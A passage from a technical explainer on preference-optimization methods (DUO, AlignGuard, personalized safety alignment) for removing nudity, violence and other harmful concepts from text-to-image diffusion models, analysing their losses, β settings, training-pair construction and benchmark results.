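$$L_{\mathrm{DUO}}=L_{\mathrm{Diffusion\text{-}DPO}}+\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{prior}},\qquad L_{\mathrm{prior}}=\lVert\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_T)-\epsilon_\theta(x_T)\rVert_2^2.$$

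The version in the paper has a second sign problem, besides the one in the preference loss. It puts $\lambda L_{\mathrm{prior}}$ inside a bracket with a minus sign in front, which, taken literally, would reward the model for drifting away from the reference on pure noise. Park and colleagues describe the term as having the opposite effect, and their experiments show this too, so they almost certainly used the plus sign above.

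Each update takes six passes through a network, three for each model. Only the trained model's passes need gradients. The reference model doesn't need a second copy of the weights, because switching off the adapter turns the trained model back into the original. Training is also quick. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025), which introduces a rival method called KSCU, reports that DUO took 628 seconds to unlearn nudity.

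### Why the cross-attention layers stay frozen

Park and colleagues don't train the cross-attention layers, through which the text prompt influences the image. They say this is to make the unlearning depend as little as possible on the prompt.

If the cross-attention layers could change, the optimizer could easily lower the loss by changing how the model responds to the words that accompany pictures of naked bodies, while leaving its knowledge of those bodies intact. The loss only measures how well the model denoises the training images, so it doesn't distinguish this solution from removing the knowledge itself. The result would be much like prompt-based erasure, even though the training data consisted of pictures. Freezing cross-attention, as ESD-u also does, forces the change into layers that process the image itself.

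Freezing the cross-attention layers reduces the dependence on text but doesn't eliminate it. Earlier cross-attention layers mix information from the prompt into the image before it reaches a trained layer, so the trained layer could still learn to respond to traces of particular words. Attacks are needed to test whether DUO's edit holds under unfamiliar wording.

The layers that DUO changes help generate every image, whatever the prompt. Park and colleagues say this makes it quite challenging to preserve the model's other abilities, compared with methods that edit the text embeddings or the weights that respond to the prompt.

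### Holding the output steady on pure noise

To protect those abilities, Park and colleagues use the output-preserving term $L_{\mathrm{prior}}$, which they apply only at the final noise level, $T$, where the input retains nothing of any image. At lower noise levels, a noised unsafe image still shows part of its content, and the reference model's prediction draws on its learned ability to complete such images. Training the model to copy that prediction would teach it what the preference loss is meant to remove. Pure noise avoids this conflict because, according to NAVER Cloud, it carries no preference information.

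This argument is strongest for the unsafe images themselves. A developer could also preserve the model's predictions on noised pictures of harmless subjects, such as bicycles and kitchens, at every noise level, with much less risk of restoring nudity. But the developer would have to collect those pictures and decide which subjects to include, whereas pure noise takes almost no effort to generate and isn't biased toward any subject.

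Matching the reference on pure noise should protect the rest of the picture for two likely reasons. First, the model uses the same weights at every noise level, so a change that would badly disrupt its predictions in general tends to show up at $T$ as well. Second, generation begins from pure noise, so if the first prediction stays close to the original model's, the coarse layout should too. The removal then has to happen in later steps, once figures and surfaces have started to form. Damage could still appear only at intermediate noise levels, where the term doesn't apply.

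The penalty term also differs from the preference loss in that it grows stronger as the trained model drifts from the reference model, whereas the preference loss weakens as training goes on. At the start the two models agree, so the penalty is zero and has no pull. Suppose the reference model predicts 0.30 for some entry. If the trained model drifts to 0.31, the penalty for that entry is $0.01^2=0.0001$. If it drifts to 0.34, the penalty is 16 times as large and the pull back toward 0.30 is four times as strong.

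With a small $\beta$, the preference loss weakens very slowly, so a separate regularization term has to limit the model's drift. Park and colleagues trained with and without this term at several values of $\beta$. They measured how often the model resisted Ring-A-Bell, a prompt-only attack, and how closely its pictures for ordinary captions matched the original model's. At similar defense success rates, the term kept the pictures much closer to the originals. The difference was largest at small $\beta$, where pictures for COCO captions became unrecognizable without the term but remained plausible with it.

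The relative size of the two parts of the loss may contribute to this pattern. The preference loss starts out ten times as steep at $\beta=1000$ as at $\beta=100$, so if $\lambda$ is the same in both runs, the output-preserving term has ten times as much relative weight at $\beta=100$.

The experiment provides good evidence for including the term. It doesn't test the argument for applying the term only at pure noise, because that would require a comparison with a version applied at other noise levels.

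### Choosing β

Park and colleagues trained separate models with $\beta$ set to 100, 250, 500, 1000 and 2000. For each model, they plotted the defense success rate against 1 minus LPIPS, which is higher when the model's images are closer to the original model's. An ideal model would be in the top right corner, blocking every attack and otherwise generating the same images as the original.

For nudity, the points form a curve with a sharp bend. Lowering $\beta$ from its largest value at first improves defense a lot and reduces resemblance only slightly. Past the bend, lowering it further improves defense little, and the model rapidly loses what it had learned. Based on this curve, Park and colleagues recommend $\beta=500$ against black-box attackers, who can only send prompts, and $\beta=250$ against white-box attackers, who have the weights.

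Defending against white-box attackers requires a smaller $\beta$ because they can use the model's gradients to search for remaining knowledge. Park and colleagues conclude that this defense requires removing the model's internal features completely, whereas bypassing them might be enough against a prompt. The relevant setting for a model with public weights is therefore presumably $\beta = 250$. Park and colleagues also advise developers to apply DUO before releasing the weights.

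The recommendations from the sweep are less general than they look, for two reasons. First, Park and colleagues read the values off curves for the same attacks that they use to report DUO's success, and a different attack might bend the curve at a different point. Second, the learning rate also changes between runs, falling in proportion as $\beta$ rises, from $3\times10^{-4}$ at $\beta=100$ to $1.2\times10^{-4}$ at 250, $6\times10^{-5}$ at 500 and $1.5\times10^{-5}$ at 2000. The runs with a larger $\beta$ therefore probably took smaller steps, so some of the apparent effect of a stronger tie to the reference model may come from less training.

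A later sweep by another group suggests how much the right value depends on the setup. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) includes DUO as a baseline on SD-Turbo and DS-V7-LCM, two generators that other developers had compressed to work in a few denoising steps. The figures below come from attack prompts for nudity.

| β | SD-Turbo: fall in detections | SD-Turbo: LPIPS | DS-V7-LCM: fall in detections | DS-V7-LCM: LPIPS |
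|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.8% | 0.0835 | 88.2% | 0.0405 |
| 250 | 39.5% | 0.0241 | 25.4% | 0.0070 |
| 500 | 16.0% | 0.0074 | 7.4% | 0.0014 |
| 1000 | 6.2% | 0.0023 | 2.2% | 0.0004 |

The paper's defense success rates match the percentage drop in the number of body parts that NudeNet detected. On SD-Turbo, for example, the total fell from 876 to 98 at $\beta=100$, a drop of 88.8%. These rates can't be compared directly with Park and colleagues' rates, which are based on counts of images.

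DUO removed only 16% of the detections on SD-Turbo and 7% on DS-V7-LCM at $\beta=500$, the value that Park and colleagues recommend against black-box attacks. The LPIPS values are tiny at that setting, so the models had hardly changed. The compressed generators, the learning rate or the length of training could explain this. Whatever the cause, a developer who applies DUO to a new generator needs to run a new sweep of $\beta$ rather than copy the recommended value.

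### Four adapters for violence

Park and colleagues found violence difficult to unlearn with a single adapter because it covers several kinds of content. They split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, ran DUO separately on each, and merged the four adapters into one.

The loss suggests why this helps. Training removes whatever consistently distinguishes the unsafe images from the safe ones. That difference is much the same across pairs about nudity, but in pairs about violence it might be a red liquid in one, a metal object in the next and a facial expression in the third. A single adapter has to fit all of these changes into the same small set of parameters, and a change that helps with one may do nothing for another. With separate training, each adapter is trained on pairs that differ more consistently.

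Even with the split, DUO blocked violence less completely than nudity. Park and colleagues attribute this to violence being more abstract and complex. Some of the gap may come from their broad question to GPT-4o, which can lead it to flag pictures that contain no violence.

The balance between safety and preservation also changed more steeply with $\beta$ than for nudity. Merging the four adapters could partly explain this. The output-preserving term limits each adapter's drift during training, but no term limits their combined drift. If each adapter shifts a prediction by 0.01 in the same direction, adding all four at full strength shifts it by roughly 0.04.

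The $\beta$ values recommended for nudity, 500 against black-box attackers and 250 against white-box attackers, don't carry over to violence. Park and colleagues illustrate DUO's results on violence with pictures from $\beta=500$ for the black-box attack, Ring-A-Bell, and $\beta=1000$ for the white-box attack, Concept Inversion, so the white-box attack has the larger value here.

### Scores on ordinary captions

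Park and colleagues tested how well the edited models still draw harmless subjects by generating images from 30,000 COCO captions and computing FID (lower is better) and CLIPScore (higher is better). They ran the same test on the original model and three prompt-based erasers.

| Model | Nudity: FID | Nudity: CLIPScore | Violence: FID | Violence: CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 13.52 | 30.95 | 13.52 | 30.95 |
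| ESD | 14.07 | 30.00 | 16.87 | 29.44 |
| UCE | 13.95 | 30.89 | 14.04 | 30.74 |
| SPM | 14.05 | 30.84 | 13.53 | 30.93 |
| DUO, β = 1000 | – | – | 13.37 | 30.78 |
| DUO, β = 500 | 13.65 | 19.88 (probable misprint) | 18.28 | 30.18 |
| DUO, β = 250 | 13.59 | 30.84 | – | – |

For nudity, both DUO models have a better FID than any of the three erasers, and their scores are within 0.13 of the original model's. The model with $\beta=250$ scores 0.06 better than the one with $\beta=500$, although the smaller value should let it move further from the reference. This difference is probably too small to mean anything.

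The CLIPScore of 19.88 doesn't fit the other results. It would mean the pictures had largely stopped matching their captions, yet the $\beta=250$ model, which has more freedom to change, still scored 30.84. Damage on that scale should also raise FID sharply, as it did when UCE removed 500 artists' styles, but here FID barely moved. Park and colleagues also describe DUO's scores as comparable to those of the other methods, and they would be unlikely to say this if CLIPScore had dropped by 11 points. The true figure is probably close to 30.

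For violence, the choice of $\beta$ matters much more. At $\beta=1000$, DUO has an FID of 13.37, the lowest in the comparison and lower than the original model's. This isn't evidence that unlearning violence improved the model's pictures, since FID can shift a little for reasons unrelated to quality. At $\beta=500$, FID rises to 18.28, the worst in the comparison, though CLIPScore stays above ESD's. The pictures that show DUO resisting Ring-A-Bell on violence come from the $\beta=500$ model, so a developer who wants that resistance can't count on also getting the lower FID.

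Park and colleagues report no error bars, according to their paper's checklist, although they repeat runs with random seeds 1 to 4 in an appendix. Without a measure of the spread, a gap of 0.1 between two methods' FID scores isn't enough to rank them. The rise from 13.52 to 18.28, however, is probably far larger than a change of seed would produce.

*Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* reports less favourable results for DUO. On nudity, DUO's FID was 15.2, close to the 15.0 of another unlearning method, RECE, and somewhat worse than KSCU's 14.1. But its unlearning accuracy, which measures how well a method removes the concept, was only 56.2%, compared with 85.4% for RECE. KSCU's developers had less reason to tune DUO carefully than Park and colleagues did, and the scores describe only one setting of $\beta$. Too large a $\beta$ could produce a reasonable FID and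 weak removal, as it did on the two few-step generators, where the pictures hardly changed and most of the nudity remained.

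## How are the safe and unsafe image pairs made?

Preference training teaches the model any consistent difference between the safe and unsafe images, including unintended ones. If the safe images tend to be brighter or to show fewer women, the model also learns to generate brighter images or to show fewer women.

Accidental differences between the safe and unsafe images do less harm than consistent ones. If the safe image has more trees in some pairs and fewer in others, the resulting updates roughly cancel over many pairs. They don't cancel if the safe image has more trees in every pair, so adding pairs doesn't help. The quality of a method for making pairs therefore depends on how closely the two images match and whether the remaining differences are consistent across pairs.

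### Editing an unsafe image into a safe one

Park and colleagues make DUO's pairs with SDEdit, an editing method that partly noises an image and then denoises it under new guidance. For nudity, the procedure has four steps:

1. Generate an unsafe image $x^-$ from the one-word prompt "naked", with a guidance scale of 7.5.
2. Add noise to it up to $t=0.75T$, three-quarters of the way along the noise schedule.
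3. Denoise the result with "dressed" as the prompt and "naked" as the negative prompt, again at a scale of 7.5. This gives the safe image $x^+$.
4. Run NudeNet on both, and generate new images if it finds no nudity in $x^-$ or some in $x^+$.

They repeat this until they have 256 pairs.

A simpler method, prompt substitution, replaces the unsafe word with a safe one and generates the second image from scratch. Park and colleagues found that this often changed things unrelated to nudity. This is to be expected, because the prompt affects sampling from the first step, when the layout forms, so a different word can change the whole picture. SDEdit skips that stage, because the edited image inherits its layout from the unsafe one.

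The filter in step 4 is important because a pair whose "safe" image still shows nudity would teach the model the wrong thing. DUO's nudity tests also use NudeNet to measure whether a defense succeeded, so any kind of nudity it misses could remain in the safe images and go undetected in the tests.

### How much of the picture survives the edit?

Three-quarters of the schedule is a lot of noise. With Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, $\alpha_t$ at that point is about 0.057, so the noised image is

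$$x_t\approx0.24\,x_0+0.97\,\epsilon.$$

Stable Diffusion compresses an image to a grid of 64 by 64 positions. At any single position, the noise is about four times as strong as what remains of the picture, so a detail of that size is lost. Large shapes are easier to detect because noise averages out over an area. In a block of 8 by 8 positions, an eighth of the picture's width, the average noise falls to $0.97/8$, or about 0.12. A colour or shade that fills the block still has a strength of 0.24, twice the noise, so the model can detect it.

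The edit should therefore keep the figure's position and rough pose, and the large areas of light and colour. The sampler has to generate the face, hair, hands, clothes and leaves on the trees again. A lower noise level would keep more of these details. At $t=0.5T$, for example, the mix is about 0.53 of the image to 0.85 of noise. But a lower level would also keep more of the naked body, and the edit might fail to add clothes. Park and colleagues don't report how they chose 0.75.

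When they introduce SDEdit in their paper, they say that the two images share similar coarse features, which is consistent with the arithmetic. When they discuss the training loss, they say that the unsafe content is the only difference between the images, and that unrelated concepts therefore stay unaffected. The arithmetic doesn't support this stronger claim, and their evidence for it is an example picture. Measuring a perceptual distance such as LPIPS over only the background would be more convincing, because it would show how much of the scene each edit replaces.

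Most of the reinvented detail should be harmless, since one face is as likely as another to end up on the safe side. Guidance is a likelier source of trouble. In the usual implementation of a negative prompt, the "naked" prediction takes the place of the no-prompt prediction in the guidance formula:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,\text{naked})+7.5\,[\epsilon(x_t,\text{dressed})-\epsilon(x_t,\text{naked})]$$

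The bracket contains everything the generator associates with one word and not the other, and the formula amplifies all of it. Most of this is clothing, but if the generator also links "dressed" with offices, formal portraits or men, the edit pushes every safe picture in that direction. The safe picture also goes through an extra round of sampling, so any trace the editing leaves, such as stronger contrast, appears only in the preferred image. Nobody seems to have checked how large these effects are in DUO's data. The output-preserving term may hide some of them.

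The violence pairs raise more doubts. Park and colleagues generate 64 unsafe images for each of four prompts and edit them toward a counterpart:

| Unsafe prompt | Safe prompt |
|---|---|
| a man, bleeding | a man, in comfort |
| a man, suffering | a man, enjoying |
| a man, with a gun | a man, with peace |
| horror | comfort |

The first three at least keep the man, but "peace" isn't an object that could replace a gun, so the prompt doesn't specify what the generator should draw in his hands. "Horror" and "comfort" have no subject in common. Their images probably differ in lighting, colour and mood across the frame, which makes it hard to isolate the unsafe part by comparing them. Park and colleagues also describe no automatic filter for violence, and NudeNet can't provide one. They report that training on violence was less stable than training on nudity and leave the link between the dataset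 and stability for later work. The looser pairs seem a plausible part of the explanation.

Their one suggestion for improving the pairs is to include harmless things that look like the unsafe ones. A set of pairs about blood, for instance, could have ketchup or red paint in both images, so that redness alone doesn't distinguish the safe image from the unsafe one. They didn't test this.

### Safe twins written by a language model

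SDEdit works from one or a few words per concept. To cover hundreds of concepts for AlignGuard, Liu and colleagues build the pairs from text instead. Their dataset, CoProV2, starts from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. A language model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, writes short captions that describe an unsafe scene around each concept, then rewrites each caption into a safe one. The image generator generates an image from each caption. This yields 23,690 pairs of prompts, with 8,000 for testing and 15,690 for training, an average of about 22 training pairs per concept.

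Liu and colleagues generate the images with the same model they intend to align, so Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL each train on their own images. This suits DPO, which assumes that the pairs resemble what the model already produces. As with DUO's procedure, the developers also don't need to collect real unsafe photographs.

The concepts come from an earlier dataset, CoPro, whose prompts were rather mild. Detectors flagged only 23% of the images generated from them. Liu and colleagues rewrote the language model's instructions, telling it to choose the offensive reading of an ambiguous word, and the share rose to 43%. The rates for two collections of human-written prompts are similar, at 36% for I2P and 47% for Unsafe Diffusion.

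Still, a rate of 43% means that the detectors did not flag 57% of the images in the unsafe role. If such an image is harmless, its pair would teach the model to prefer one harmless picture over another. The problem may be smaller than that, because Q16 and NudeNet miss a good deal of unsafe content. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* applies a broader classifier, based on a model that processes both images and text, and reports a rate of 86% for CoProV2's unsafe prompts. The true share of bad pairs is probably between 14% and 57%. Liu and colleagues don't describe removing them.

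How well the two images match depends on the rewriting. Liu and colleagues say that it removes every reference to the unsafe concept while changing the meaning as little as possible. But in the instruction printed in their supplement, they tell the language model to turn the core idea into a very positive statement, and they allow the new sentence to be the opposite of the old one. In an invented example that the instruction would permit, a caption about a gang threatening a man in an alley becomes one about friends celebrating with a man in a sunny park. The two images would then differ in place, weather and expressions as well as in the threat.

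Changes like these go in the same direction in every pair, so more data can't fix the mismatch. If the safe captions are always cheerful, the model learns to prefer cheerful pictures and might then avoid gloomy but harmless subjects, such as a funeral or a ruined house. Liu and colleagues also don't mention starting both images from the same noise, an easy way to make the layouts more alike.

AlignGuard points out that its model's output keeps the pose and overall layout of the original model's output for the same unsafe prompt, and attributes this to the paired training. The pairs may well contribute, but a lightly tuned model often keeps its layout anyway when it starts from the same noise, so the pictures don't show how closely the training pairs matched.

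### What if the preferred image is a refusal?

Developers usually train language models to refuse harmful requests. The equivalent for an image generator would be to produce a blank picture or a warning, which would remove the need to make a safe version of each unsafe image. Liu and colleagues tried both on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a plain black frame as the preferred image for unsafe prompts in one run and the unsafe image with a warning sign on top in another.

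| Preferred image | IP (lower is safer) | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Warning sign over the unsafe image | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Paired safe image | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The original model's IP on CoProV2 is 0.51, so all three choices removed a lot of unsafe content, but the safe twin removed the most. The other two columns show more about how pairs work. A black frame differs from the unsafe image in everything, including the people, the room and the light. Training toward it pushes the model away from all of these at once, and FID rises well above the original model's 69.77.

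The warning sign is the opposite case. The two images are identical outside the sign, so this pair is the best matched of the three, and training on it harms ordinary pictures least. FID and CLIPScore are both slightly better than with the safe twin. However, the images now differ only in the sign, and any unsafe content it leaves uncovered appears in both images and cancels out. That would explain why more unsafe content survives training. A close match is therefore of little use unless the remaining difference is the unsafe content itself.

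These are single runs, so the small differences in FID and CLIPScore between the last two rows could be due to chance. The difference in IP, 0.07 versus 0.16, looks more reliable. The black-frame model's IP of 0.21 is somewhat surprising, because a model that had learned to produce black images for unsafe prompts would give a detector almost nothing to flag. Perhaps a solid black image is too different from what Stable Diffusion normally generates for a small adapter to learn to produce it.

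SafeGen, a 2024 method, uses a blurred version of the unsafe image as the target. According to Park and colleagues, who developed DUO at about the same time, SafeGen uses supervised learning to train the model to produce the blurred image instead of the unsafe one. They object that this is less precise about what it removes, and that training on blurred images could damage the model's general ability to generate images. Blurring does remove detail from the whole area it covers, but only an experiment could show whether the damage spreads to ordinary images, and Park and colleagues don't include SafeGen among the methods they compare with DUO.

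### Do closely matched pairs train better?

The refusal experiment varies several things at once, so it can't isolate the value of matching. *D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) provides a cleaner test from outside safety research. Its goal was to make Stable Diffusion 2.1 follow prompts more faithfully, for example by drawing a cat that is actually driving a car. The usual approach generates several images from one prompt, scores them, and trains with DPO on good and bad ones. Hu and colleagues argue that the images in such a pair differ so much in background, style and structure that the model can't learn which difference made one image preferred.

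Their method builds a third image with the content of the good picture and the setting of the bad one. It starts from the same noise as the bad picture and denoises it again with the same prompt. During this process it borrows from the good picture, but only in the area where the good picture shows the objects that the prompt names. Cross-attention gives the location of that area, since it records which parts of the image respond to which words. Inside the area, the method replaces the keys $K$ that self-attention uses, and it treats the values in the same way:

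$$K_{\text{new}}=M\circ K_{\text{good}}+(1-M)\circ K_{\text{own}}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the objects are and 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The result looks like the bad picture with its main subject corrected. Training then uses this image as the preferred example and the bad picture as the rejected one.

Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of pairs on three types of prompt, with 40 training prompts each and three random seeds. With the same amount of training data, the matched pairs almost always gave a higher CLIPScore, and 22 human raters also preferred the resulting pictures. The figures below are for prompts the model hadn't seen in training, on a scale with a maximum of 1 rather than 100.

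| Type of prompt | Original model | DPO with ordinary pairs | DPO with matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal doing something | 0.3725 | 0.3733 | 0.3758 |
| Colour and material of an object | 0.3396 | 0.3407 | 0.3446 |
| Position of two objects | 0.3213 | 0.3230 | 0.3276 |

The matched pairs produced about four times the gain of the ordinary ones, but the gains are tiny, at most 0.0063. Hu and colleagues also used CLIP to choose the training images, so a model could have learned to score well on CLIP in particular, although the human ratings make this less of a worry. The comparison probably understates the benefit of matching, because whenever a constructed image scored worse than the good image used to make it, Hu and colleagues used an ordinary pair instead.

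*D-Fusion* supports matching for unlearning only by analogy. Its ordinary pairs come from a single prompt, so most of their mismatches are accidental, and matching mainly gives the model a clearer signal from the same number of examples. Safety pairs made from two different prompts also have systematic mismatches, so matching should matter at least as much for them. Matching may have a drawback, because closely matched images have similar gradients, and DPO can then make the model worse at generating both.

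Hu and colleagues also claim that edited pictures are unsuitable for this kind of training because they lack a denoising trajectory, the record of the noisy versions a picture passed through, which their training objective needs. That would seem to rule out SDEdit. But the Diffusion-DPO loss in DUO and AlignGuard adds fresh noise to the finished image instead, so those methods can train on any image.

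A masked edit might suit safety pairs better than SDEdit does. SDEdit at $0.75T$ redraws the forest along with the body, whereas a mask could confine the change to the body. Masking would work less well for horror or harassment, which don't occupy a definite area of the picture.

### How many pairs are enough?

Training DUO to remove nudity takes very few image pairs. Park and colleagues trained it on between 1 and 1,024 pairs and tested each model against Ring-A-Bell prompts. Defense improved up to 64 pairs, after which the trade-off between safety and preservation barely changed. All the pairs came from the same two words, so additional pairs probably added little new information. The experiment tested only nudity and one attack, so it doesn't show that 64 pairs would be enough for violence.

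Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard on fractions of CoProV2 and say that performance falls as the dataset shrinks. Their numbers are less tidy.

| Share of training data | Pairs (approx.) | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 | 0.10 | 72.87 | 27.30 |
| 25% | 3,900 | 0.16 | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% | 7,800 | 0.17 | 72.76 | 27.20 |
| 100% | 15,690 | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The full dataset gives the best result in every column. But between 10% and 50%, more data made the model less safe, with IP rising from 0.10 to 0.17. CLIPScore stays at about 27 for all three subsets, far below the original model's 33.52, then jumps to 32.32 with the full dataset. If the amount of data were the cause, a fivefold increase from 10% to 50% should have made some difference. The pattern looks more like a change in some other setting between the subset runs and the full run, or a lot of random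 variation between runs. Repeating each run with several seeds would help tell these apart. The experiment supports using all of CoProV2 but gives little evidence of what a dataset twice the size would achieve.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. DUO's 64 pairs all concern one concept. At that rate, AlignGuard's 723 concepts would take about 46,000 pairs, three times as many as it trains on. AlignGuard therefore depends on overlap between concepts, so that a pair about a stabbing also helps remove images of shootings.

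### Who decides which image is preferred?

Humans don't rank the images in DUO's dataset or CoProV2, so all the judgment is made earlier, in choosing the concepts and wording the instructions.

CoProV2 leaves much of that judgment to a language model. The dataset's hate category includes the concept "leftist", and the example prompt for it describes extreme leftists killing people. The scene is plainly violent. But the instructions require each unsafe caption to be offensive and to contain the concept word, so this political label appears in the data only in connection with something terrible. The rewriting step forbids synonyms and indirect references, which would tend to remove the group from the safe caption too. The image generator could then learn to avoid the group as well as the violence.

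*Personalized Safety Alignment* questions whether one ranking should apply to everyone. A medical teacher may need anatomical pictures that a parent would want to block. Its dataset, Sage, therefore attaches a user to every pair, and the order of the images depends on what that user accepts:

| Prompt | User's limits | Preferred image | Dispreferred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Any | Safe | Unsafe |
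| Unsafe | User bans the concept | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | User allows the concept | Unsafe | Safe |

To build Sage, the researchers randomly combined age, gender, religion, and mental and physical health to create 1,000 imaginary users, then had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, infer what each would want to avoid. The same model wrote the prompts. The researchers instructed it to rewrite each harmful prompt by keeping the original layout, background and style and replacing the harmful element with a neutral substitute. This is much closer to the ideal of a matched pair than CoProV2's very positive statement. They generated the images with a separate model, FLUX.1-dev, because it follows prompts more accurately. The dataset contains 44,100 pairs covering 810 concepts.

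Three human experts checked a sample of 300 pairs and largely agreed with one another (Fleiss's kappa was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). They judged whether the unsafe image showed the intended harm and whether the rewriting had removed it. They didn't judge whether the limits that the language model gave each user profile were ones such a person would want, for example a 60-year-old Christian woman with depression.

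Training freezes the original generator and adds a second set of cross-attention layers. These take a numerical summary of the user's profile as input, just as the existing layers take the prompt, and the network adds the two outputs. The loss is Diffusion-DPO with the user's profile as an extra input. The researchers tested the method on five profiles, from L1, a 35-year-old man who bans only non-consensual content, to L5, a five-year-old girl for whom all seven personal categories are banned. The table gives the IP on Sage's prompts.

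| Model | Unmodified | L1 | L3 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.505 | 0.256 | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| SDXL | 0.580 | 0.390 | 0.291 | 0.096 |

The user's profile makes a large difference on SDXL but surprisingly little on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the smaller model, almost all of the reduction in unsafe content already appears at L1, the profile for a user who is supposed to accept nearly everything, and the strictest profile removes only a little more. So the smaller model seems to have learned mainly to make safer images regardless of the profile.

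A second measure, the pass rate, is the share of images that contain nothing the user bans and clearly show whatever the prompt requests and the user allows. The personalized SDXL had a pass rate of 68%, compared with 57% for the best alternative, an AlignGuard model whose prompts a language model had rewritten for each user. For users who weren't in the training data, the rates were 65% and 54%. GPT-4.1-mini, which had generated the users' preferences, again judged the images, but its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human experts.

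A user's demographic details alone were a poor guide. The unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed 22% of the time. The pass rate was 38% when the model received only those details, 51% when it received only the explicit lists of banned and allowed categories, and 64% when it received both.

The training pairs may partly explain why the AlignGuard baseline in these experiments did worse than Liu and colleagues reported. Retrained on Sage's data, it lowered the IP of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CoProV2 only from 0.432 to 0.363, whereas they report 0.07 with their own pairs. FLUX.1-dev generated Sage's training images, which may have hurt the result because they didn't resemble what Stable Diffusion produces. This can't be the whole explanation, because the personalized method trained on the same images and reached 0.129 with the L5 profile. Much of the gap may come from differences in tuning and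 in how the two groups ran the detectors.

The training also works less well on concepts that the pairs don't cover. The broader classifier flagged 12.4% of the personalized model's images for harmful concepts that Sage covers. For concepts outside the dataset, it flagged 35.2%, still far below the original model's 85.5%.

The researchers accept that some limits shouldn't be personal. In their impact statement, they call for a fixed safety floor against material such as child sexual abuse imagery, with personalization only above it. They also warn that guessing someone's limits from demographics risks stereotyping, and they recommend letting users set limits directly, which fits the result for demographic details.

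Choosing where to put the floor is also a judgment. Sage treats illegal activity, copyright infringement and political content as universal categories and leaves them out of the personalized training, but it treats hate, self-harm and violence as personal. Many people would draw that line elsewhere. The floor would also need a separate enforcement mechanism, because the training pushes the model toward the unsafe image for every concept a user allows. Users of a publicly released model could also enter the most permissive profile or remove the added layers.

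## How can one model be trained against many kinds of harm at once?

AlignGuard covers 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including hate and illegal activity. Liu and colleagues train a separate LoRA adapter for each category, applying the Diffusion-DPO loss twice to every pair of images, and then combine the seven adapters into one.

### The same pair under two prompts

Each entry in CoProV2, AlignGuard's dataset, holds an unsafe prompt $p^-$, a safe rewrite $p^+$, and the image that the generator made from each. Both losses prefer the safe image and differ only in the prompt:

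$$L_{\mathrm{align}}=L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^+,x^-,p^-),\qquad L_{\mathrm{con}}=L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^+,x^-,p^+)$$

Training minimizes the sum of the losses. One of the paper's unsafe prompts is "People fighting on the street, spilling blood all over." Suppose the safe rewrite is "People dancing on the street." The first loss favours the picture of the dancers even though the prompt describes a fight. This discourages violent images, but it also trains the model to draw something the prompt didn't describe, which the model can easily learn to do by relying less on the text altogether.

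An example with invented numbers shows how the second loss blocks this shortcut. The reference model denoises a picture better when the caption fits, so its noise-prediction error is 0.100 with the right caption and 0.110 with the wrong one. A model that ignores captions has an error of 0.105 with either caption.

| Image | Prompt | Reference model | Model that ignores the prompt | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
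| Dancers (safe) | Fighting | 0.110 | 0.105 | −0.005 |
| Fight (unsafe) | Fighting | 0.100 | 0.105 | +0.005 |
| Dancers (safe) | Dancing | 0.100 | 0.105 | +0.005 |
| Fight (unsafe) | Dancing | 0.110 | 0.105 | −0.005 |

Under the unsafe prompt, ignoring the text lowers the error on the dancers and raises it on the fight, so with $\beta=500$ the first loss falls from 0.69 to 0.007. Under the safe prompt, ignoring the text has the opposite effect on each error, and the second loss rises from 0.69 to 5.0. The sum rises from 1.39 to 5.01, so training on both losses discourages this shortcut. A change that makes the fight harder to denoise under both prompts lowers both losses.

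When Liu and colleagues added the second loss, IP fell from 0.16 to 0.07, FID fell from 74.82 to 70.96, and CLIPScore rose from 30.78 to 32.32. They write that dropping the loss lowers FID and raises CLIPScore, which is the reverse of what their table shows. The table is probably right, since it fits their conclusion that the second loss protects the model's other abilities.

The added loss was meant to protect utility, but it also more than halved the unsafe output. This may be because the model can no longer lower the loss by ignoring words, so it has to change how it handles the unsafe picture itself. Two losses per pair may also simply amount to more training, which the ablation doesn't rule out because it has no version with one loss and twice the steps.

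AlignGuard has no counterpart to DUO's output-preserving term. Its second loss covers only the safe captions in CoProV2, so nothing in the objective directly preserves the model's output for unrelated prompts, such as a request for a picture of a bicycle.

### Why train seven adapters?

Liu and colleagues noticed that performance fell as they trained on more concepts together. They suspect that the task depends too much on context, since a knife is harmless in a kitchen scene but not in a scene where someone is threatening a person with it. Within one category the images vary less, so the visual pattern that makes a scene violent or sexually explicit should be easier to learn. Park and colleagues split violence into four adapters for much the same reason.

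In the related area of concept erasure, *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing sub-concepts one after another removes the parent concept more effectively than erasing them all at once. However, its examples are everyday things such as cars and couches, and erasing concepts in sequence isn't the same as training adapters separately and merging them.

Each adapter has rank 4 and trains for 2,000 steps. On one GPU, training all seven takes about 14 hours for Stable Diffusion and a little over five days for SDXL. The method then merges the adapters, because loading all seven into the generator together can make them interfere with one another, and running each one separately would multiply the computation needed for every image.

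### Choosing neurons by counting

Liu and colleagues' merging method, Co-Merge, assumes that different harms depend on different neurons, with some responding to blood, for example, and others to bare skin. It then looks for the adapter that responds most strongly at each neuron.

1. Draw 100 unsafe prompts from the training data, spread evenly over the categories.
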